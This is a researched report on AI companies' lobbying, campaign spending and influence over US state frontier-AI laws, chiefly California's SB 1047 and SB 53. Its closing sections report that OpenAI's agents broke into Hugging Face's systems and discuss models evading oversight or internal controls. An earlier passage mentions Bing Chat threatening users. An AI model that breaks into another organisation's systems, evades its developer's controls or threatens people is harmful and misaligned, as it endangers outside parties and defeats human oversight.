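| Jan–Mar 2025 | – | – | – | – | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | – | – | – | – | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | just over 1 | – |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | – | – | – | – | about 0.8 | – |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.56 | 1.02 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 5.99 | – | – | about 1.4 | 1.97 | 1.20 |
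| Jul–Sep 2026 | – | – | – | 2.15 | 2.11 | 1.53 |

Two entries are calculated. Anthropic's figure for late 2025 is its $3.1 million total for the year minus its earlier spending that year, and Nvidia's for the spring of 2026 is worked back from the 53.5% rise that Infobae reports for the next quarter. Some entries are missing, but UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021 and that Google regularly spends more than $3 million.

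Anthropic's spending rose almost sixfold over the period and OpenAI's nearly tripled. Meta still spends far more than either, but it also lobbies on content moderation, digital taxes, privacy and online safety, so only part of its total concerns AI. Nvidia's figures aren't strictly comparable with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes some work on state laws and some appeals to the public, while the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. According to Infobae, this difference is why the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the three companies' combined third-quarter spending at about $7.5 million when the filings add up to $5.79 million.

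These are tiny sums for companies of this size. At the $65 billion run rate reported in August, Anthropic was earning about $16 billion a quarter, so it spent roughly one dollar in every 7,700 on federal lobbying. It could easily spend ten times as much, so the amounts are a poor guide to how much a company cares about a rule. The number of lobbyists may be a better one. In the first quarter of 2026, the six companies in the table employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress. Outside firms earned almost $130 million from AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI, according to Tanglis and O'Grady's *Generative Influence*.

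Safety rules are only one of the subjects. Anthropic's filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists:

- the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act;
- export controls in the AI Overwatch Act;
- the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make the developers of data centres bear their electricity costs;
- President Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence".

OpenAI reported lobbying on copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information with each other. It lobbied lawmakers on the last of these while they were asking whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest firms. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the companies have lobbied as much to deter regulation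 as to win government support for their industry.

A company doesn't have to disclose whether it supports or opposes a bill it lists. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that readers have to look for that in the company's public positions. The company also doesn't have to name the officials it met or divide its spending by subject, so Anthropic's entry for the Kids Online Safety Act could represent one phone call or a month's work. People who spend less than 20% of their working time lobbying for a company don't count as its lobbyists, so a chief executive can spend a day in senators' offices without registering. Under the definition that OpenAI and Anthropic use, the federal total excludes spending on state lobbying, although the states have passed the only American laws on frontier models.

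### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

American companies can't give money to federal candidates, but they can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms.

The Leading the Future network wants a single national framework with light rules to replace state laws. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) traced $125 million to donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) puts the amount given by Brockman and his wife at $25 million. That is the Brockmans' own money, and OpenAI can support a law that the network dislikes. Still, OpenAI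 asked Congress for mandatory rules in the same month that Brockman, according to the New York Times, backed out of giving the network another $25 million. The network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which can run issue ads without naming its donors.

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, two former members of Congress, founded the rival network, Public First, to back candidates who want stricter rules. Public First Action had raised $80 million when Scripps News looked at the records, half of it from Anthropic itself. That $40 million is more than four times what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying from January 2025 to September 2026. Meta also launched its own committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation of AI, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

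NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a pro-safety advocacy group, was therefore wrong about these two networks when he told reporters in October that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. His claim is closer to the truth if one includes what rich individuals gave elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) counts $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, mainly for Republicans, and Musk put more than $445 million into the election. But Musk has many political interests besides AI, and one can't tell from a list of his donations how much he gave because of each.

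On 3 November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future, the industry's network, won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First elected 10 of its 17. Leading the Future had the higher success rate, but it had supported many candidates in safe seats, which raises a committee's success rate without changing who wins. WIRED found that most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The most expensive was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* attributes that spending to Leading the Future's Republican arm and a related committee.

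Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The network spent $8 million against Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned at the time against reading the result as a simple case of money working. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two other state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help, but they might have won anyway, since it was a good year for Democrats everywhere.

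Super PACs may also influence politicians they never oppose, in ways that election results don't show. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thinks Leading the Future meant to intimidate lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety. If a representative drops a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign, no filing will record it. The threat looks weaker after November than it did in June, although Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

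### Experts' view of the channels

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about the industry's influence on American rules. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before these committees existed. The researchers spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, and to people at universities, research organisations, think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. None then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

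| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: meetings, dinners, events | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence through research funding and jobs | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or choosing which to release | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
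| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The counts measure what these experts believed, not whether any channel changed a rule. Showing them a list may also have prompted some of their answers. The low figure for donations is out of date because the super PACs came later.

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, which is the opposite of the charge that companies want regulation as a moat against competitors. Only three interviewees raised that possibility, and one of them thought it made no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars. Citing press reports, Wei and colleagues also say that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

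Companies can set the agenda for regulation quite openly. Some interviewees thought they did so through voluntary safety frameworks. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and two years later SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. The legislature may have just thought the idea was sensible, but a law costs a company less when it builds on what the company already does. The former congressional staffer suggested this as a motive for large companies, since competitors would then have to meet a standard that the large companies already met.

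The same staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details because they have the numbers and the official doesn't. A government's lack of expertise helps the company directly here, because an official with no engineers can accept or reject a developer's claim about what a test showed but can't repeat the test. CAISI can repeat some tests, under agreements that developers are free to refuse.

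### Evidence from public comments and research

Written comments to American agencies are an unusually easy channel of influence to study. An agency that proposes a rule usually has to invite comments from the public and consider them before deciding. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses these comments to test the common fear that companies win on AI regulation by supplying more technical information than anyone else, which researchers call information capture.

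The researchers gathered comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, choosing only those to which the government later responded. They removed short comments, most of them from individuals, and duplicates from mass campaigns, which reduced the total from 13,698 to 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its work against 101 documents they had marked by hand. About four in five of the citations it extracted were correct. They then compared types of commenter statistically, allowing for the length of each comment and for differences between organisations and between proposals.

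A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, most often to websites. Comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups contained more than nine, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited laws more than three times as often as the firms they represent did, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations.

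They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Only 38 commenters, 5% of the total, produced over half of the self-citations, and more of the 38 were civil society groups than businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer-reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

This is good evidence against one version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with studies. It is much weaker evidence about influence, because the study did not measure what agencies did with the comments. A company may not need citations if officials already treat it as the authority on its own models. The study's "business" category also includes every kind of firm, and a frontier developer may behave quite differently from the average one. Tran and colleagues see a conflict between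 how little businesses cite and their calls for "evidence-based policymaking", but they don't show that the firms making those calls are the ones that cite little.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that policy needs evidence, but they object to calls for strong evidence before any regulation, because the companies that would be regulated control so much of it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers learned little from it. The industry also produces and funds a lot of AI research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading conference. If officials wait for proof in these conditions, the lack of proof becomes a reason to wait longer.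 Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used this argument to delay regulation for years.

Casper and colleagues' most pointed example is an article in which 17 researchers called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies. A note added to the article later said that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should have known about these ties, but they don't make the argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues warn against assuming that everyone who asks for evidence sides with industry.

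The two positions are also fairly close, because both groups want more evidence. A duty to report incidents would produce it, and is a much smaller commitment than a ban on training a certain kind of model. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first rules should be of this less committal kind. A company that asks for more evidence before it accepts regulation should find such a rule easy to support. If it opposes the rule, its request for evidence looks like a way to delay.

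### Moves between companies and government

Companies also hire people who know how officials think. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that OpenAI hired a former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy. Bloomberg Government found that the rising AI lobbying firms included one run by a former Google antitrust counsel and another led by a retired Virginia congressman.

Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed gave two older cases. Cédric O had been a senior French official and a critic of the technology industry. He then co-founded Mistral, a French AI developer, and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. In Washington, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, went to work for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Hiring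 the aide may have helped Microsoft get the second seat, but there could be other reasons.

The interviewees disagreed about whether such moves already mattered much. Several expected them to matter more once there were rules to interpret, because the people who wrote the rules would know best how to argue about them. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few experts worked outside the industry. A government that refused to hire anyone from an AI company would have trouble finding people who understand frontier models. One that pays much less than the companies will keep losing the people it trains. Some companies also fund technical posts inside government. The former congressional staffer thought that more technical knowledge made offices somewhat less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation, which could be because staff had adopted the industry's views or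 because they had judged those forms correctly.

Disclosure law covers only some of the former officials who work for the companies. Registered lobbyists have to list the senior government posts they have held in the past 20 years. A former official who advises a company on strategy and rarely meets anyone in government doesn't have to register.

### Influence on outcomes

Showing that a company changed a decision requires knowing what officials would have done without its influence. Calling the change capture also requires showing that it went against the public interest. None of the records described so far can establish either point on its own. Tran and colleagues cite research that found business comments had a larger effect on federal rules in general. But they also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' mentions of public comments came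 with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies mention comments partly to protect their rules in court.

Lobbying spending is particularly hard to interpret, because companies lobby hardest when they are in trouble. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying than in any earlier quarter, and in June the government used export controls to stop the spread of its Fable model. OpenAI and Anthropic both set new spending records in the summer, and the Federal Trade Commission sent both companies civil demands for information about safety incidents and privacy. These events don't show that lobbying harmed the companies, because the trouble probably came first in some cases and nobody knows how much worse the result might have been without the lobbying.

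The industry has also lost fights in which its position was clear. Several of the largest companies wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI, but the proposed ten-year moratorium failed in 2025. According to Investor.bg's *OpenAI, Meta и Google се съпротивляват на идеята за щатска регулация*, which relays Bloomberg, companies then persuaded White House advisers to put a version of the idea into the administration's AI plan that July. The plan directed agencies to keep AI-related funding from states with overly restrictive rules. It was non-binding and therefore much weaker than a statute, but it didn't need a vote in Congress.

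Campaign money may even have worked against its donors. Axios observed in June that the industry's groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters by spending so much on it. That visibility may hurt companies because they have the most influence over subjects that few people follow, such as the definition of an incident or the wording of an exemption. By November, two-thirds of the voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. According to an Intercept analysis published days before the vote, the two big networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

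## What the companies asked of the American states

Federal lobbying filings don't show which side a company took. State bills provide better evidence, because anyone can compare successive drafts and see what was removed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. New York followed with the RAISE Act at the end of 2025, and Illinois with SB 315 in 2026.

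Over those two years the bills became much milder and then a little stricter again. SB 1047 and an early draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits, but the version of SB 53 that Newsom signed did not. The requirement returned in Illinois, this time with OpenAI's support.

### SB 1047 and the objections to it

Scott Wiener, then a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed it that August by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill mainly covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million.

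The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set rules for developers' conduct as well as for what they published. It required developers to take reasonable care that their models didn't pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or something comparably grave. Developers could not release a model that posed such a risk. Before they began training a model, they needed a way to shut it down promptly.

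The duty of care also covered many copies that other people had modified. Suppose Meta published a model's weights and a stranger removed the safeguards from a copy, without retraining it, so that it would help with cyberattacks. The bill still treated the copy as a derivative of Meta's model and required Meta to have taken reasonable care to prevent that kind of harm. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. But a company that gives its weights away can do little about how others modify or use them, so the bill was hardest on open models. That probably explains part of the opposition from Meta and from investors in startups that build on such models.

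Google and OpenAI opposed the bill too, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says the large companies argued that the bill would chill the AI economy. Anthropic took a middle position and in July 2024 asked for amendments, including less enforcement before any harm occurred. The final text allowed fines for safety violations only if they caused harm or created an imminent threat. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, said California should probably pass it.

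OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate AI, and raised national security concerns. Longterm Wiki reproduces a reply, apparently Wiener's, that Congress had not acted and that California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had followed the same argument. He added that OpenAI had repeatedly promised to carry out the safety evaluations the bill required. Pointing to those promises is a good answer to a complaint about the cost of testing but a weaker one to a complaint about legal risk, because a company may be willing to run the tests and still not want a court to decide whether it took reasonable care.

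Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed that the matter was urgent but wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended incident reporting, stronger whistleblower protections and more transparency about safety practices. Wiener based SB 53 on that report.

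### The two California bills compared

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Mainly those whose model took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | All those above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The developer's own published framework |
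| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Shutdown | Required capability, in place before training | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty, but the framework must describe the use of outside assessors |
| Test results | Records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Published summaries |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
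| Sign-off | Yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer | No duty |
| Internal use | Covered by the general duty of care, with no regular report | Regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees who work on risk |
| Data centres | Identity checks on customers able to train a covered model | No duty |
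| Updating the thresholds | By regulation, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models | By the legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

The biggest loss between SB 1047 and SB 53 was the rule on release, under which a court could have found that a developer had released a model it should have withheld. SB 53 leaves that decision to the developer, which must publish how it decided.

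The incident rules in SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in what they cover as well as in their deadlines. SB 1047 covered any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through, for example, a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls. Under SB 1047, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to California's attorney general within 72 hours, though its lawyers could have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased. OpenAI disclosed the break-in even though, according to Politico reporting cited by The Next Web, it did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules.

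SB 53 adds regular reports on the risks of models that a company uses only internally and an official way for the public to report incidents, neither of which was in SB 1047. Its revenue test also protects a young company that spends heavily on one large model. But SB 53 leaves out nearly every provision of SB 1047 that let the state overrule a developer's judgment.

### What SB 53 requires

A large developer's safety framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. Developers only have to explain whether and how they deal with each risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) stresses that the bill sets no particular standard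 for any of these subjects.

The developer must then follow the framework it has written. Modest promises are easy to keep, and falling short of an ambitious one breaks the law, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to recommend vaguer promises. Publicity gives companies a reason to promise more, since customers and critics can compare their frameworks. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

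When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller developer only has to list basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model handles and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The report can be published at the same time as the model, which gives outsiders no time to object before release. It can also form part of the "system card", the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

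Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The summaries matter because a company may use its strongest model for months before releasing it. The public can't see them, though the California Legislature allowed the office to share incident reports with other authorities, including the federal government.

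Under California's SB 53, employees who work on catastrophic risk can take evidence of a serious danger, or of a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on their response to a complaint. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. The employee can also sue personally (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), but only the attorney general can sue over the law's other duties. These protections may be the strongest part of SB 53 for a state with few inspectors, because the employees they cover already know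 what the company is doing.

### How SB 53 became narrower

Even SB 53 was stronger in its earlier drafts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, along with protection for contractors who report dangers. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, and made assessments of internal use confidential instead of public.

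Another cut removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers. This could matter more than the lower penalty because the technology changes every few months.

Most of the recorded opposition came from trade groups. In early September 2025 the Senate Rules Committee listed eight business and technology associations as opponents, among them TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. OpenAI, Google and Meta were not on the list. But the same document also left Anthropic off its list of supporters, while the Assembly's analysis two days later included it, so the absence of the other three is weak evidence that they had no objection. Trade groups also let companies oppose a bill without putting their own names to it, so it is hard to know which cuts each company wanted.

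The Chamber of Progress, another technology association, gave the fullest argument against the bill. It argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was so vague that responsible developers could be punished, and that published reports could help competitors and attackers. It also objected that detailed safety plans would burden startups, and that a threshold based on $100 million of computing costs would cover harmless systems. These last two objections largely didn't apply to the final text, which has no such threshold and requires frameworks only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The Assembly's staff noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the amendments.

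Anthropic endorsed the narrower version of SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the legislature made the last of these amendments. It was the only frontier developer to back the bill publicly before the final votes. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8, according to the Senate Rules Committee and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year to the day after his veto, and called it a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports.

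### OpenAI's letter of August 2025

About seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI proposed to him that California treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they "sign onto" a parallel framework, such as the EU's voluntary code of practice, or enter a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced it would sign the EU code and had already agreed to work with CAISI, so it would have qualified under either option.

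Under the proposal, a company would qualify by signing, and Lehane didn't suggest that California check whether it then kept its commitments. The European route at least led to a detailed set of safety commitments. The federal route was much easier, since OpenAI's agreement with CAISI was voluntary and covered testing for capabilities related to national security. Read literally, the proposal would have let a company with such an agreement satisfy California without publishing a framework, reporting an incident or protecting a whistleblower.

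Lehane made a reasonable case against duplication, arguing that national bodies can do tests that need secret information and a state can't. But SB 53 called for companies to disclose what they were doing, not for California to test models, and a state office can receive disclosures without security clearance. He also warned that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese competitors, which were unlikely to obey them. In a public post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) pointed to the roughly 1,000 AI bills then moving through state legislatures. That was a fair description of a messy situation, although only a few of those bills dealt with catastrophic risk.

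The law Newsom signed gives companies far less than Lehane wanted. Equivalent federal standards can replace its requirements only for incident reporting, and a developer that chooses to follow such a standard and then violates it also violates California's law. Neither the EU code nor a company's own agreement with CAISI would count as a federal standard.

Critics doubted that OpenAI wanted harmonized rules. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at the company, thought its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". He noted that OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for a federal law. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds argued that a company sincerely worried about a patchwork of state laws would campaign for a federal law with SB 53's main duties in it. OpenAI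 did ask Congress for something close to that in 2026, so the criticism fits the company less well today. It still seems right about the summer of 2025, when no federal standard existed that could have replaced SB 53.

### Whether OpenAI fought SB 53 or supported it

Two accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 are incomplete. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that OpenAI lobbied against the bill, while Lehane says in his September 2026 post that OpenAI "has supported" it.

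The 2025 letter, sent while SB 53 was before the legislature, asks for an exemption that would have left many of the bill's duties without effect, though it doesn't name the bill or ask Newsom to veto anything. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026), Nathan Calvin says OpenAI consistently worked to weaken both SB 53 and SB 1047. Calvin isn't neutral, since he is general counsel of Encode, an AI safety group that co-sponsored SB 53, and OpenAI subpoenaed him over his work on the bill. But Lehane told the same reporter that he and his colleagues had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the two governors, whose offices he called "incredibly important". The two sides therefore agree that OpenAI lobbied Newsom's office over the content of the law, but disagree about whether the result was worse.

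Newsom's spokesperson said it was false to suggest that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. Newsom may well have wanted a narrow law without prompting, since he had already vetoed a broad one.

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it, The Next Web reports, so saying only that the company "has supported" the bill would wrongly suggest that it helped to pass it. Some of the confusion comes from mixing up SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier California bill. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, for example, says that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, when that bill did not yet exist and the company was fighting SB 1047. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 openly, tried to soften SB 53 without openly calling for its defeat, and praised SB 53 once it was law.

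### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as California's SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and replaced most of the text with language close to SB 53. Calvin says that OpenAI weakened the bill, largely by pressing Hochul to follow California. Her office did not answer Politico's request for comment. New York's law is still somewhat stricter than California's, because it kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created an office to oversee developers.

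The bill's author, Alex Bores, later became the best-known target of the investor-funded network Leading the Future. Super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature by May 2026, Politico reports. Both companies have many interests in California, so the spending doesn't establish their position on any particular bill, but state legislators who write AI laws will have noticed it.

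Illinois's SB 315 adds compulsory third-party audits to the disclosure and reporting duties of the earlier laws. OpenAI endorsed the bill in May 2026, while the legislature was still considering it. This pleasantly surprised Calvin, who had expected the company to ask for a copy of the California and New York laws, without audits. He thought its conduct in Illinois looked like a deliberate change of approach after a period that was "extremely reactive and haphazard".

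This endorsement is better evidence of support than OpenAI's praise for SB 53, because the company gave it while the outcome was still open and the bill added a duty not found in existing state laws. However, the bill's audits may be less demanding than those in SB 1047. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, describes them as independent verification of "key disclosures". By that description, an auditor in Illinois mainly checks whether a company's statements about itself are true, whereas an auditor under SB 1047 would have checked whether the company met the law's own duties, including the duty of reasonable care.

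### Reverse federalism

Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism". Large states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard in practice, and Congress eventually writes that standard into federal law. He lists three core elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Americans usually think of federalism as states trying different policies and Congress possibly adopting one that works, whereas under reverse federalism the states would try the same policy. Calvin remarked that the strategy "seems kinda like normal federalism to me".

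The strategy began after Congress had failed to stop the states from regulating. OpenAI had long wanted one federal framework to override state rules, and PYMNTS interpreted the 2025 letter as a turn towards the states after the proposed moratorium collapsed. Lehane told Politico that heavily Democratic states such as California were going to regulate anyway, and that the open question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. This closely matches the second motive discussed earlier, heading off stricter law. He also said that a role for government gives the public confidence in the technology, which is the third motive.

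His model was data privacy, where technology lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, mainly because they didn't let people sue over violations. According to Politico, the AI laws Lehane favours also generally add little new liability and are more permissive than safety advocates would like. If every state copies a law that the largest companies helped to soften, those companies' preferences become the national standard without a vote in Congress.

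Lehane's own July article gives that criticism some support. He warned states against "policy creep" and against taking on technical reviews that he thought federal experts should do. A state that revived SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases would presumably have done both. He had practical reasons, since states have no access to classified information and 50 different testing regimes would waste a lot of effort. But federal experts had no power to require anything of developers. Until Congress gives them that power, keeping states out of a subject leaves it to voluntary agreements.

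The common model has become stricter over time. Illinois added audits in 2026, and OpenAI has also backed independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. The model also had support outside the industry. Encode and two other advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and dozens more supported it, knowing that a stronger bill had been vetoed. A rule that both a safety group and a developer can accept may be a reasonable compromise, or it may be the most that a governor worried about losing an industry will sign. The legislative history can't settle which, because nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed the audits and higher penalties if the companies had not spoken up.

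### OpenAI's requests after the break-in

In a LinkedIn post on 21 August 2026, just over five weeks after Lehane warned against policy creep, OpenAI asked California to impose duties that no other state had. In the meantime, it had learned that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI said that SB 53 should require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger security throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

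OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web, although Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks 18 days earlier. OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly. In the wording Engadget quotes, the monitoring would look for behaviour that could both get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data, so a model that took over a website without reaching anything confidential might not count. The notice Lehane proposed in September is broader, because it also covers a model that materially alters or destroys another organisation's protected systems.

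Granting the request would have restored part of what California lost when SB 1047 was vetoed. That bill treated a model's unrequested behaviour and the failure of its controls as possible incidents even if no one had been hurt. Calvin welcomed the request. He said policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release, and that it helps when OpenAI tells them so. A sceptic could reply that the duty would require little more of OpenAI, which by September said it was monitoring everything its new Astra model did, while competitors would have to adopt the same practice. Calvin and the sceptic could both be right, and the rule might be a good one either way.

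The request also came late, in the last days of the California legislature's session, when it wasn't clear that anyone could amend SB 53 in time. OpenAI could have asked for such a duty at any time in 2025, when legislators were narrowing the bill's definition of an incident. The break-in is a good reason for OpenAI to change its mind, but its support came too late to help prevent the break-in.

On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. AB 1864 would require gene synthesis companies to screen orders under federal standards, to guard against biological weapons. SB 1119 would protect children who use companion chatbots through age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls. OpenAI had already supported SB 1119 in a letter to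 Newsom in late August, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026).

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past, without saying which, and said that it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could affect only whether Newsom signed them. As Lehane describes the bills, SB 1119 is also the only one whose main duties would fall on a company like OpenAI. The others deal mostly with assessors, auditors and gene-synthesis firms. Supporting them is useful, since independent assessment will need qualified assessors, but it is weak evidence of how much regulation OpenAI would accept for itself.

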